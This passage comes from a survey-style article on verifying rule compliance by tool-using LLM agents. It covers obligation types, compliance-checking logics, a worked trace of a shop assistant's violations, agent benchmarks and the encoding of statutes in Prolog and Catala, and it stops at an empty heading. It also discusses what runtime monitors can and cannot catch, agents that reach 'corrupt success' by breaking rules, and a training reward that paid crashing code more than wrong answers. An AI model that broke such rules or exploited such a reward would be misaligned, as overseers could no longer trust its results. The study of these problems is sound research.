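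*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts agent policies by how much of the trace a monitor needs. A monitor can apply a ban on refunds above £500 from the current tool call alone. To apply R2, it has to look back and check that the assistant verified this particular customer. If an identity check were valid for only 15 minutes, the monitor would also need the time of the check. A monitor that looks only at the structure of the trace cannot check policies about the meaning of free text. R1 is partly such a policy, because somebody has to recognise that a sentence contains an address.

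### Types of obligation

Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn (2016), in *Normative Requirements for Regulatory Compliance*, classify obligations by when they are in force and by what violates them. Suppose an obligation to make p true is in force from step n to step m of a trace.

| Type | Requirement | Violation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | p at the single step where the obligation is in force | p is false at that step | Block a card at the moment the caller reports it stolen |
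| Maintenance | p at every step from n to m | p is false at any of those steps | R7: keep the session recorded |
| Achievement | p at least once by step m | Step m passes and p has not been true | R4: notify within 24 hours |

A prohibition such as R1 works like a maintenance obligation with negative content, since "no improper disclosure" has to be true at every step.

An achievement obligation is preemptive if acting early counts. The agent then violates it only if p was false at every step up to m, including the steps before n. *Evaluation of Compliance Rule Languages for Modelling Regulatory Compliance Requirements* gives the example of a train conductor who must show a service card during a ticket inspection but has already shown it. If the obligation is non-preemptive, only steps n to m count. R4 has to be non-preemptive, because otherwise the assistant could email the privacy officer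 and read out the address a minute later without having to email again.

An obligation is perdurant if it stays in force after the agent violates it. For example, a customer who misses an invoice's due date has violated the duty to pay but still owes the money. A duty to remind a customer about a delivery the day before it arrives is non-perdurant, because nobody needs the reminder after the parcel has arrived. *Evaluation of Compliance Rule Languages* adds that the duty to pay becomes non-perdurant if the customer returns the goods. It seems clearer to say that the return cancels the duty, because a customer can return goods before or after the due date.

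Finally, an obligation is compensable if the rules provide another duty that makes up for violating it. The violation remains uncompensated if the agent also violates that second duty. R1 is compensable if R4 and R5 count as its repairs, as in the compensation chain described earlier. R7 is not compensable, because none of the nine rules deals with a gap in a recording.

The wording of a rule often leaves its type unclear. R4 doesn't specify whether the notice is still required after 24 hours. R5 requires the shop to suspend access but sets no deadline. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025), which adds time to a policy language, defines an obligation without a deadline as one that nobody can violate. Under that definition, the shop could leave the account open forever without breaking R5. In the same language, an obligation expires and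 can no longer be enforced once its deadline has passed. That suits the delivery reminder, but if it applied to R4, the privacy officer might never hear about the disclosure.

### How compliance checking works

Business process compliance checking usually starts from a diagram of the tasks in a process, with branches for choices and for tasks that can happen in any order. Each path through the diagram gives a possible trace. The checker then goes through each trace as follows:

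1. An analyst annotates every task with its effects. "Read out the address", for example, has the effect "disclosed".
2. The checker works out the state after each task by updating the previous state with the task's effects.
3. It applies the rules to that state to find new obligations, and adds them to the ones still in force from earlier steps.
4. It compares the obligations with the state and marks each one as fulfilled, violated or still pending.
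5. After a violation it activates the next duty in the compensation chain, and keeps the violated duty in force if that duty is perdurant.

Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, in *Towards an Abstract Framework for Compliance*, define the update in step 2 like this, where L is the current state and E is the set of effects:

L ⊕ E = (L \ {¬e : e ∈ E}) ∪ E

The new state keeps every old fact that the effects don't contradict, and adds the effects. (If an effect is itself negative, the update removes the corresponding positive fact.)

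The assistant might pause the recording while a caller reads out a card number, as many call centres do to keep card details out of their files. R7 has no exception for this.

| Task | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| Open the session with recording on | open, recorded |
| Pause the recording | open, ¬recorded |
| Resume the recording | open, recorded |
| Take the order | open, recorded, ordered |

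The last state is the same as in a session without a pause, because the update removed "¬recorded" when the recording resumed. A checker that examines only the last state will pass this session, although the assistant broke R7 in the second step. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for tasks that agents complete by violating the rules.

In Colombo Tosatto and colleagues' framework, a maintenance duty stops being in force after its first violation and returns only if its triggering condition occurs again. This doesn't affect a check of whether the session was free of violations. But if an assistant used the framework to decide what to do next, a single gap in recording the call would end its duty to record the rest.

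The same steps can guide an agent while it works. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an engine for an in-car assistant. The engine estimates the state a draft plan would produce, then lists the actions the policy still requires, except those the assistant has already taken or included in the draft.

### Process Compliance Logic and Regorous

Process Compliance Logic (PCL) combines the defeasible rules described earlier with compensation chains and the types of obligation above. Governatori, in *A Short Introduction to the Regorous Compliance by Design Methodology*, describes a closely related language under the name FCL. It marks a maintenance obligation as [OM]. Achievement obligations have longer labels that also record whether they are preemptive and whether they are perdurant. For example, [OANPP] stands for an achievement obligation that is non-preemptive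 and perdurant. The shop's rules could become:

personal ⇒ [OM]¬disclose ⊗ [OANPP]notify ⊗ [OANPP]suspend

session ⇒ [OM]recorded

A translator can't write the first line without asking the shop whether a late notice is still due.

The tool Regorous carries out the checking. It takes an annotated process diagram, generates the traces, and passes the rules to the reasoning engine SPINdle. If a process doesn't comply, Regorous reports the traces, tasks and rules involved. It can check a process at design time using abstract data, follow a single case while it runs, or replay a log for an audit. Governatori reports pilot projects in banking, insurance, telecommunications and building, including an evaluation against Australia's consumer protection code for telecommunications.

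Design-time checking can be slow because the number of traces grows quickly with the number of tasks. Ten tasks that can run in any order give 3,628,800 traces. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether at least one trace complies is NP-complete, but Governatori writes that this limit didn't seem to matter in the pilot projects.

Loops are a further difficulty because they can make a trace arbitrarily long. Regorous follows each loop only once, but a rule such as "lock the account after three failed identity checks" seems to need more than one pass. An audit of a language-model agent avoids both problems because it covers one finished trace. However, an agent that chooses its own steps doesn't come with a diagram of everything it might do, so it is harder to check at design time.

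In Governatori's definition, a trace complies if the agent fulfilled every obligation or compensated for each one it violated. A process is fully compliant if all its traces comply, and partially compliant if at least one does. So a fully compliant process can still include violations in every trace, as long as the agent compensates for each one.

*Evaluation of Compliance Rule Languages* compares seven languages on nine requirements from a financial process. Four of them, including PCL, can express all nine. However, Hashmi and Governatori (2018), in *Norms modeling constructs of business process compliance management frameworks*, found no existing framework that fully supported all the types of norm.

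### A worked trace

The trace below covers R1, R4, R5 and R7. It assumes the shop has settled two open points: a late notice is still due, and R5 allows four hours for the suspension. R1 is in force throughout, so the third column lists only the other duties.

| Time | Event | Other duties now in force | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:00 | The call and the recording begin | R7 | No violation |
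| Mon 09:02 | The assistant reads out the address on the account before checking the caller's identity | R7; R4, notice due by Tue 09:02 | Violation of R1 |
| Mon 09:04 | The caller passes the identity check | R7, R4 | R2 permits disclosure from now on, but the violation of R1 stands |
| Mon 09:05 | The recording stops | R7, R4 | Violation of R7 |
| Mon 09:07 | The recording restarts | R7, R4 | The assistant is following R7 again, but the violation stands |
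| Mon 09:10 | The call ends | R4 | R7 no longer applies, and its violation has no compensation |
| Tue 09:00 | The assistant drafts the notice but doesn't send it | R4 | R4 is pending, with two minutes left |
| Tue 09:02 | The deadline passes | R4, overdue; R5, suspension due by 13:02 | Violation of R4 |
| Tue 10:30 | The assistant sends the notice | R5 | The notice is no longer due, but the violation of R4 stands |
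| Tue 11:30 | The security team suspends access | None | R5 fulfilled, which compensates for R1 and R4 |

The trace as a whole doesn't comply, because the violation of R7 has no compensation. Without the gap in the recording, it would count as compliant despite the violations of R1 and R4. The result is rather harsh on the customer, who turned out to be the caller and loses access because the assistant sent an email late.

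The assistant broke R4 at 09:02 on Tuesday, but nobody did anything at that moment, so a log that contains only actions would have no entry for it. In Colombo Tosatto and colleagues' framework, deadlines are conditions on states rather than clock times, so somebody has to add a "24 hours have passed" event to the trace. They also assume that the last state of a trace triggers every deadline. If the log stopped on Monday evening, the checker would report a violation of R4 even though the assistant still had more than half a day to send the notice.

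The notice also raises the question of who was at fault if it arrived late. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), a study of service agreements for agents, treats fault separately from whether someone met the deadline. The system has the agent try again if it never made the request, and waits and checks again if the service was slow. A later recovery does not cancel the missed deadline in either case. Another question is whether the notice stays in effect. In *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026), which tracks duties across several agents, later events can revoke a duty's fulfilment. An assistant that recalled its email before the privacy officer had read it would then owe the notice again.

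### Do agents follow the required order?

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) writes procedural rules in a temporal logic and checks them against agents' traces. For example, G(search → F cite) requires every search to be followed eventually by a citation. The paper tests seven models on procedures of 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools do simple arithmetic, so a wrong answer is unlikely to come from a lack of knowledge.

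All seven models did worst on the overall order of the calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94.4% of the time but passed only 15.3% of the ordering checks. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-397B, answered correctly in 98.9% of runs and passed 62.2% of those checks. Both made the required number of calls in at least 95% of checks, so they failed mostly by making calls in the wrong order rather than by leaving them out.

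Some of these failures came from running calls in parallel that should have run in sequence. This can be harmless with arithmetic tools, but at the shop, an assistant that checked a caller's identity and read out the address in the same step would break R1, even if the caller passed the check.

The method can also stop an agent in time for only some rules. A monitor can block a disclosure that comes before verification, but it can't detect a broken "eventually" rule until the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez leave such rules to a check afterwards, and their benchmark includes no rules about timing. The weakness also appears in *MANTRA* (2026), where none of the six models reached very high procedural compliance.

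### Do models notice missing steps?

An omission is harder to find than a forbidden action because nothing in the trace marks it. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, had GPT-5.6 Sol label the safety failures of coding agents. GLM-5.3 left out a necessary safety step in 56.92% of the runs in which its code worked, and took a forbidden action in 30.00% of them.

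They then built a test of whether models can spot the omissions. It has 240 traces of real coding agents, half with unfulfilled duties (339 in total) and half with none. In one typical case, an agent uses a secret key legitimately but doesn't remove it afterwards. The best of the 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8, found 48.97% of the unfulfilled duties. No model listed all the unfulfilled duties and nothing else in more than 10% of the traces that had any. The three existing guard models each found at most 5.60%, and one of them, Llama Guard 3, never reported an unfulfilled duty.

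The average share of duties that five models found fell from 42.82% when at most four actions followed the earliest duty to 25.48% when more than sixteen did. It also fell from 58.33% in traces with one missing duty to 23.56% in traces with five. These two effects may overlap, because Feng and colleagues measured the distance from the earliest duty, and a trace with five duties is more likely to have an early one.

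These results probably overstate the difficulty for a model that has a rule set. Feng and colleagues' models received only the task and the trace, so they had to infer what safety required. Two experienced engineers reviewing the labels agreed on the complete set of duties 82.2% of the time, which suggests that the task is reasonably well defined, though they were correcting a model's draft. A judge given R4 doesn't have to infer that a notice is due, but it still has to keep track of that duty sixteen actions later, and the study doesn't measure this separately.

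### Do agents act on time?

Agents often handle time badly. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025) found that the models that failed its deadline checks always recommended acting, even when no time was left. These were small models, but *AgentTime* (2026) notes that agents still make timing errors when they receive timestamps.

*ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated clock to test 38 models on tasks with items that expire, such as temporary download links. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77.8% of runs. But 24 of the 33 tasks also required the agent to copy long strings exactly, so the score doesn't measure timekeeping alone. Letting a link expire also differs from missing a deadline under a rule, because the agent can often request another link.

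*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) comes closer to R4. Its agents go through a simulated week of 80 steps, choosing everyday activities while remembering to carry out 81 tasks at the right time or after the right event. The score, F1, combines the share of due tasks the agent carried out with the share of its actions that were due. The best result was 65.1%. Tasks that depended on a source the agent had to check unprompted, such as email, were much harder, and the best set-up carried out 15.8% of them. The shop's assistant would face the same problem if the fraud team placed a hold without telling it.

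### Duties that outlive their deadline

*PM-Bench* treats every task as non-perdurant. Under Liu and Gabriel's formula, an agent that does a task after its time window has closed gets two errors, one for missing the task and one for acting when it wasn't due. An agent that never does the task gets only the first error, so its main score is higher, although the benchmark records late completions separately. For the privacy officer's notice, doing the task late should score higher than never doing it.

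No published test appears to measure whether models recognise that a duty continues after its deadline. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) reviews recent benchmarks that test whether agents notice that a deadline has expired, act within a time window or discard outdated information. It describes none that tests whether agents recognise what they still owe after missing a deadline.

If the assistant in the worked trace were asked at 10:00 on Tuesday which duties it has, the correct answer would be the notice and the suspension. If the shop had made R4 non-perdurant, the correct answer would be the suspension alone. The final verdict is the same under either reading, so a test that scores only complete traces wouldn't show which reading the model had used.

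A strong model would probably send the late notice anyway, because it is familiar with advice on data breaches. It could do that without understanding the rule, and might then send a delivery reminder after the parcel had arrived. There also seem to be no tests of whether models know when acting early counts, or whether they resume a standing duty such as R7 after breaking it once.

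## Turning regulations into programs

Regorous and similar checkers apply rules that somebody has already written in a formal language. Translating a whole statute into such a language takes a long time, and the translator has to settle many questions that the text leaves open. Researchers have done this by hand since the 1980s, and several groups now use language models to do it.

### The British Nationality Act

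*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues, 1986) translated the 1981 Act into Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. Under the Act's first section, someone born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, their mother or father is a British citizen or is settled in the country. This provision already has almost the form of a Prolog rule. When a user asks whether a particular person is a citizen, Prolog works backwards from the question to the conditions and then to the facts.

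The Act also presumes that newborn babies found abandoned in the country meet these conditions "unless the contrary is shown". The programmers could express this with negation as failure, which means that Prolog treats any statement it can't prove as false. A foundling therefore counts as a citizen until somebody adds facts about the parents that show otherwise.

Cross-references made the work harder than it looked from the first section. Later provisions depend on when someone became a citizen and under which section, so the programmers had to go back and add those details to rules they had already written.

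The Act suits Prolog partly because it consists mostly of constitutive rules. Its program therefore doesn't need the operators O, F and P or a record of violations, unlike a program for the shop's rules.

### Four of the shop's rules in Prolog

R1, R2, R3 and R6 fit into a few lines. Ana, a customer, has passed the identity check, and her account is under a fraud hold.

```
personal_data(X) :- order_history(X).               % R6
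forbidden(disclose(X, C)) :-                        % R1
    personal_data(X), \+ permitted(disclose(X, C)).
permitted(disclose(X, C)) :-                        % R2
    belongs_to(X, C), verified(C), \+ r2_suspended(C).
r2_suspended(C) :- fraud_hold(C).                   % R3

order_history(orders17).
belongs_to(orders17, ana).
verified(ana).
fraud_hold(ana).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `\+` means "it can't be proved that". To find out whether the assistant may read Ana her past orders, we run this query:

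```
?- forbidden(disclose(orders17, ana)).
true.
```

Prolog starts with the clause for R1. It uses R6 to prove that the list is personal data, then tries to prove that disclosure is permitted. The list belongs to Ana and she has passed the check, but R3 suspends R2 because of the hold. The attempt fails, so disclosure is forbidden.

Each clause corresponds to one rule, so someone who knows the policy can check the program against the text line by line. The program is also easier to update when the policy changes. If the shop decides that a hold no longer matters once the fraud team has spoken to the customer, the programmer only needs to add a condition to the clause for R3, instead of rewriting one long formula for R1.

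The program has a weakness that doesn't show up in this query. To Prolog, "forbidden" and "permitted" are only names, and nothing makes them opposites. Suppose the shop lifts Ana's hold and adds R10, the rule against reading out a full card number:

```
forbidden(disclose(X, _)) :- full_card_number(X).   % R10
```

With her card number added to the facts, the program returns "true" both for whether reading the number to her is forbidden and for whether it is permitted. Defeasible deontic logic at least treats these conclusions as conflicting, but someone has to rank them.

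Mismatched names can also cause trouble. If the fraud team's system records Ana's hold as `account_hold(ana)`, Prolog can't prove `fraud_hold(ana)`, so R3 doesn't apply and the program permits the disclosure. SWI-Prolog, a common version of the language, stops with an error if `fraud_hold` isn't defined anywhere. But a single `fraud_hold` record for another customer prevents that error.

### LegalRuleML and Catala

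LegalRuleML is a standard XML format for storing legal rules. It separates constitutive rules from rules that require, forbid or permit something, and it can record that one rule overrides another or that a duty compensates for a violation. Each rule can carry a link to the passage it came from, the dates when it was in force and the name of the person who encoded it. The format can also hold rival interpretations of the same passage. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) treats LegalRuleML as independent of any one logic, so a separate tool has to convert the rules before a reasoning engine can use them.

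Catala, which Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced in 2021, is a programming language for tax and benefit law. Its basic unit is a default rule with a list of exceptions. American tax law, for example, lets people exclude up to $250,000 of the profit on selling their home, and a later paragraph replaces this figure with $500,000 for certain couples who file jointly. A Catala program evaluates such a rule in this order:

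1. It checks the exceptions. If exactly one applies, the program uses its value, here $500,000.
2. If no exception applies, it checks the default rule's own condition and uses the default value, here $250,000.
3. If two exceptions apply and neither is ranked above the other, it stops and reports a conflict.

In Catala, exceptions can have their own exceptions, so R3 could be an exception to R2, which is an exception to R1. If R10 were a second exception at the same level as R2, Catala would report the conflict over Ana's card number that the Prolog program missed. However, Catala has no operators for obligation or permission, so a programmer would have to treat "may disclose" as a yes-or-no value to compute.

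A Catala file contains the text of the law, with the code for each article directly below it, so programmers can easily find the code to review when the legislature amends an article. The compiler assembles the scattered pieces into a working program, which lets the programmer follow the order of the statute even when an exception comes many pages after its rule. Lawyers can take part in the review, and this seems useful. While encoding French family benefits, Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the official implementation.

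### The cost of encoding by hand

Cristani and colleagues timed fourteen people, some with legal training and some without, as they translated seven Italian legal texts into defeasible deontic logic. The translators averaged about four seconds per character, or two hours for a page of 1,800 characters. The fastest rate works out at 54 minutes a page and the slowest at just under three hours. (The paper gives 3 hours 57 minutes for the slowest, which doesn't match its own figure of 5.91 seconds per character.) The average agrees well with an anecdotal estimate of four to five pages a day for experienced coders, given by Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*. They also say these coders are at serious risk of burnout.

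At four seconds per character, encoding the Italian criminal code would take about 484 hours, or twelve weeks of full-time work. Testing adds more time, because encoding test cases took as long per character as encoding the law, though Cristani and colleagues had assumed it would take hardly any time.

They found errors in only 6% of cases on average and conclude that legal coding is reliable. This seems optimistic, because they chose the fourteen participants from about thirty volunteers for their success in practice tasks. They also acknowledge that the error rate would rise if different people encoded the laws and the test cases.

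One of their examples shows how easily errors get in. Under Article 575 of the criminal code, anyone who causes a death faces at least 21 years in prison. A participant encoded this as a compensation chain, in which a ban on causing death is followed by a basic punishment, and added a second rule to set the length of the sentence. As printed, the first rule uses the term "basic_punishment" and the second "basic_punishement". This may be only a printing slip, but a reasoning engine would treat the two terms as unrelated, so the program would run without reporting an error and produce no prison sentence.

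Implicit conditions are harder to spot. Cristani and colleagues give the example of a ban on running in a quiet area. A coder may think it too obvious to write down that someone in a wheelchair isn't running, but the program has only the conditions it is given. In another of their test cases, Mario buys arsenic and poisons the brother who has mistreated him for years. The encoding includes a rule that these facts amount to premeditation, so the program concludes that Mario must go to prison for life. The coder made the legal judgement by writing that rule. Another participant argued that the brother's behaviour was provocation and should count in Mario's favour.

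Experienced coders also disagree about ordinary provisions. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three of them encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act. When they worked separately, none of their rules and at most 10% of their terms matched exactly. In a second round, on different sections, they agreed on a vocabulary first. About 85% of their terms then matched in meaning, but only 26% to 53% of their rules did. Some differences are harmless, as when one person writes "if A or B, then C" and another writes two rules. Others are differences of interpretation, which Horner and colleagues point out only a court can settle with authority.

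### Language models as translators

Horner and colleagues then had language models do the encoding. They split the complaints section of Australia's consumer protection code for telecommunications into short passages. The prompt explained the logic step by step and gave three worked examples. They compared the output with an expert's encoding of the same passages, which contained 52 rules.

With this prompt, OpenAI's o3 wrote 57 rules, 36 of which matched the expert's in both conditions and conclusion. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 44 passages from other sections also matched 36 but wrote only 45 rules. The best systems therefore reproduced about 69% of the expert's rules. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. For example, one passage requires a supplier to explain its internal priorities if a customer is unhappy with the timescale or asks for urgent treatment. The expert encoded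 only the first condition, and the scoring penalised models that included both.

The models had more trouble making the rules work together. Under one clause, a supplier may close a complaint only if the customer consents or if the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a term for "has complied with clause (c)" but did not use it when they encoded clause (c), so the permission to close a complaint on that ground could never apply. They also gave one idea several names, such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days", and o4-mini used 96 terms where the expert used 69. Giving the models a list of earlier terms made them reuse those terms more often, but in the wrong places.

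Horner and colleagues left out rankings between rules because the code contained few of them, so their study provides little evidence of how models translate exceptions. One worked example in their prompt is also questionable. The clause it translates forbids suppliers to disclose personal information about a complaint, except with the customer's consent or as required to manage a complaint with the industry's ombudsman. The example turns the ombudsman exception into a duty to disclose whenever the ombudsman asks, but the wording seems only to lift the ban, much as R2 lifts R1. Because nothing ranks the new duty above the ban, the logic would derive neither when the two conflict.

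### DeonticBench

Dou and colleagues tested translation on a much larger scale in *DeonticBench*, whose tasks cover five kinds of question and supply the relevant rules. In one tax case, Alice's husband died in 2016, she supports a son and she paid six farm workers. To calculate her 2017 tax of $68,844, a solver has to work out that she counts as a surviving spouse, apply the matching tax bands and add the tax she owes as an employer.

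Models either answer directly or write a Prolog program that contains both the rules and the facts, sometimes guided by worked examples. The table shows the best result among eight general-purpose models on the hard tasks. For tax owed and baggage fees, the score is the percentage of correct amounts. For the rest, it is macro-F1, which averages the model's performance on the two possible answers.

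| Question | All tasks | Hard tasks | Best direct answers | Best generated programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 100 | 35 | 41.2 | 44.4 |
| Whether a claim about tax is correct | 276 | 30 | 70.0 | 52.7 |
| Airline baggage fees | 300 | 80 | 37.8 | 90.8 |
| Outcome of an immigration appeal | 242 | 28 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| State housing law, yes or no | 5,314 | 78 | 32.1 | 46.8 |

Neither method is consistently better, and the margins of error are wide, about 15 percentage points either way for tax owed. GPT-5.2-Codex, a specialised coding model, did slightly better than the general models on tax owed, with 45.8%. The way the hard tasks were chosen also puts the programs at a disadvantage. Dou and colleagues had three models each write two programs for every task, and a task became a candidate for the hard set if any of the six failed. People then removed the unclear cases.

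Programs did best on baggage fees, where worked examples raised o3's score from 18.5% to 90.8%. All the airline cases use the same policy, so a correct example probably gives the model much of the fee table in working Prolog. If so, the model is mostly reusing an encoding rather than writing its own. On tax owed, however, worked examples lowered o3's score from 44.4% to 15.2%.

Dou and colleagues also looked at why programs failed, using cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt. Applying the wrong rule caused 96.8% of the housing law failures with worked examples and 93.5% without them. The statutes in the hard housing tasks average under 600 tokens, so length doesn't explain this. In the tax calculations, the most common cause was getting the facts wrong, such as a taxpayer's filing status, and for baggage fees it was arithmetic.

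The housing figures may partly reflect doubtful reference answers. For example, the reference answer to whether eviction cases in Michigan are first heard in a municipal court is "yes". But under the statute, the municipal court is a proper place to start a case in districts where the district court isn't operating, a condition the reference program leaves out. A model that included this condition could answer "no", and its program would apply a different rule from the reference program.

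*DeonticBench* mostly tests whether a model can select the right rule and calculate the result. Few questions seem to depend on what someone must do after a violation, or on whether a permission lifts a prohibition. In one of the immigration cases, the person who posted a bond breached it by failing to produce a foreign national when asked, but the task is only to predict whether the appeal succeeds.

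### Training a model to write the programs

Dou and colleagues also tried to improve Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in three stages. They first trained it to imitate the reference programs, then to prefer those programs to the ones it had written before training. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote programs and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

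With worked examples, the full training raised the baggage-fee score from 15.9% to 60.4% and the immigration score from 10.3 to 46.4. Without worked examples, the baggage-fee score stayed close to zero, so the model hadn't learned to encode the fee policy from its text. No version reached 10% on tax owed with any kind of prompt.

The reward may have contributed to this. A program that didn't run could still earn up to 0.2 if its terms resembled those in the reference program, while one that ran and gave the wrong answer earned nothing. A model could therefore earn more reward by writing code that crashed than by making an arithmetic mistake. This has some merit in tax law, where no answer is often safer than a wrong one, but it does little to help the model learn to calculate.

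### Letting the model search the rules

For the hard tasks, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, put the statute in a file and let the model search it with ordinary command-line tools, run Python and take as many steps as it needed within ten minutes. The model didn't have to translate the rules into a formal language.

On tax owed, GPT-5.2 rose from 30% to 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%, both well above the earlier best of 44.4%. The direct scores in the two studies differ considerably for some models, so comparisons within this study are safer. Among open models, Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%, but Qwen3.5-397B, the largest in the same family, rose from 53% to 77%, the highest score of all. That rise conflicts with Dou and colleagues' conclusion that the method helps frontier models and harms open ones.

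Slowness may partly explain why the other open models did poorly. Across the whole benchmark, about a quarter of the open models' runs in this set-up hit the ten-minute limit, compared with 1.7% for the closed ones. Even so, every open model scored 5% or less on baggage fees, including Qwen3.5-397B, which got none right.

It isn't clear which part of the method produced the gains, because the study doesn't test searching the rules separately from doing the arithmetic in Python. The search may matter less, since the tax rules are only about 6,100 tokens long and fit easily into a prompt.

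### Checking loan applications

Rules can also be translated into structured records that a language model applies, instead of code that a solver runs. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at the Austrian bank Erste. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the bank's lending policy one paragraph at a time and writes each relevant rule as a record with separate fields for the requirement, its condition and any exception. The model then checks a loan application against each record and explains its verdict.

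The policy has 90 paragraphs, many of which concern internal procedures. Each of five extraction runs produced 34 to 36 rules, and 33 rules appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. So extraction was stable, but not necessarily accurate, because the model could misread a paragraph the same way each time.

Voboril tested the system on 11 real applications with 13 known "policy exceptions", the bank's term for departures from policy that staff may be allowed to make but must document. The system found 11 of the 13 exceptions. In one of the two misses, it identified the exception but marked the rule as satisfied because the application already mentioned the exception. This is arguably a fault in the choice of verdicts, which combine whether an exception applies with whether staff have documented it. In the other miss, the system could not determine whether some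 loan conditions belonged to the new loan or an old one.

The system also found problems that human reviewers had overlooked, such as missing collateral. Voboril reports that it tends to flag too much. Nobody checked all the findings, so the false alarm rate is unknown, though it matters a great deal to reviewers with many applications.

The bank's staff can inspect and correct the records before using them, which is one of the main advantages of a formal program. But a model still has to interpret the records each time it uses them, so the same application could get different verdicts on different days.

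### Programs or direct answers

A program's main advantages are that people can inspect it and that it applies the same rules in every case. It also does arithmetic reliably. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on the collection of tax cases that *DeonticBench* also drew from. It supplied a hand-written Prolog version of the statute, so the models only had to translate the facts of each case into Prolog. All 12 calculated tax more accurately this way than by answering directly, though GPT-4o improved from 10% to 82% and GPT-5.1 only from 82% to 83%. On yes-or-no questions about the law, however, all 12 did better when they answered directly.

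Kordjamshidi and colleagues then changed the numbers in the statute and in the cases. On yes-or-no questions involving sums, GPT-5's direct accuracy fell from 98% to 73%, while its accuracy with Prolog stayed at 95%. The researchers attribute such drops partly to models having seen the original cases in training. Another possible reason is that false claims in the new tests were off by only 1% to 5%, which makes them hard to reject without an exact calculation. When GPT-5 had to calculate the tax itself, its direct score fell only from 80% to 74%. The researchers had made the same changes to the Prolog statute, so no model had to translate an amendment. The result is good evidence for updating the program when the statute changes, but it doesn't show that models can make those updates.

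Programs also make it easier to withhold an answer. In an earlier study by William Jurayj and colleagues, whose figures Kordjamshidi and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5 got 76% of the tax problems right and 24% wrong when it answered directly. When it wrote programs that used the hand-written statute, it got 50% right and 2% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest because its code failed the checks. An accountant could work through the unanswered problems by hand, but would have no easy way to tell which of the direct answers were wrong.

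The drawback is that a solver repeats a translation error every time the error applies. If a translator forgets R3, the shop's program will disclose data during every fraud hold, while a model that reads the policy each time might make that mistake only occasionally. A real case is Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which automated an unlawful way of calculating welfare overpayments. The government pursued hundreds of thousands of people for debts they didn't owe.

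Checking only a program's final answers can miss such errors. The reference program for the immigration bond case in *DeonticBench* correctly concludes that the appeal fails. But as printed, it can classify the breach as substantial only if the person appealing has argued that the official notice was defective. Without that argument, the program would find no substantial violation, but the appeal would still fail for a different reason, so a test of the outcome alone would not reveal the mistake. To find it, a tester would have to remove the argument from the facts and check whether the program still classifies the breach as substantial.

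## Unclear terms, missing facts and gaps in the rules

A reader who knows all nine of the shop's rules and how they fit together may still be unable to work out what they require. This can happen for four reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Problem | Example at the shop | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A term is unclear | An unidentified caller asks, "Is her address still 12 Elm Street?" Answering yes may or may not count as disclosing the address under R1 | Interpret the rule |
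| A fact is missing | A verified customer asks for her past orders, and the assistant can't see whether her account is under a fraud hold (R3) | Look up the fact |
| No rule covers the case | After a call, a customer asks the assistant to delete the recording. R7 applies only during the session | Apply a default |
| Two rules conflict | A regulator asks for a customer's address. R9 requires an answer, R1 forbids it, and neither rule has priority | Escalate to someone with authority |

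Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin drew similar distinctions in 1971. They separated gaps in the rules from "gaps of knowledge", where a fact is missing, and "gaps of recognition", where nobody can tell whether a term applies. The response has to fit the kind of gap. A database check can reveal a fraud hold that no amount of thought about R3 would, but it can't settle whether "yes" counts as disclosure.

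### Open texture

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example of an unclear term, a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly applies to an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart later called this kind of uncertainty "open texture". Whoever writes the rule can add a list of vehicles, but can't foresee everything someone might bring to the park.

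"Disclose" in R1 has the same property. Reading out an address to a stranger clearly counts, but it is unclear whether confirming an address the caller already suspects does. It probably should, because otherwise a caller could try one address after another until the assistant said yes.

Some American judges and scholars have suggested asking language models what a word means to ordinary speakers. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that the models' answers changed too easily to be reliable and correlated at best moderately with people's.

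Models also disagree with each other. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, had five open-weight models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. They measured disagreement as entropy:

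D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of judges that reached verdict y. With logarithms to base 2, D is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. Telling every judge to interpret the rule in the same way, such as narrowly, generally reduced D on the five most disputed rules. But judges can agree on a wrong answer, and these rules were unusually vague. One required responses to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". R1 would probably cause less disagreement.

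### How constitutive rules connect facts to rules

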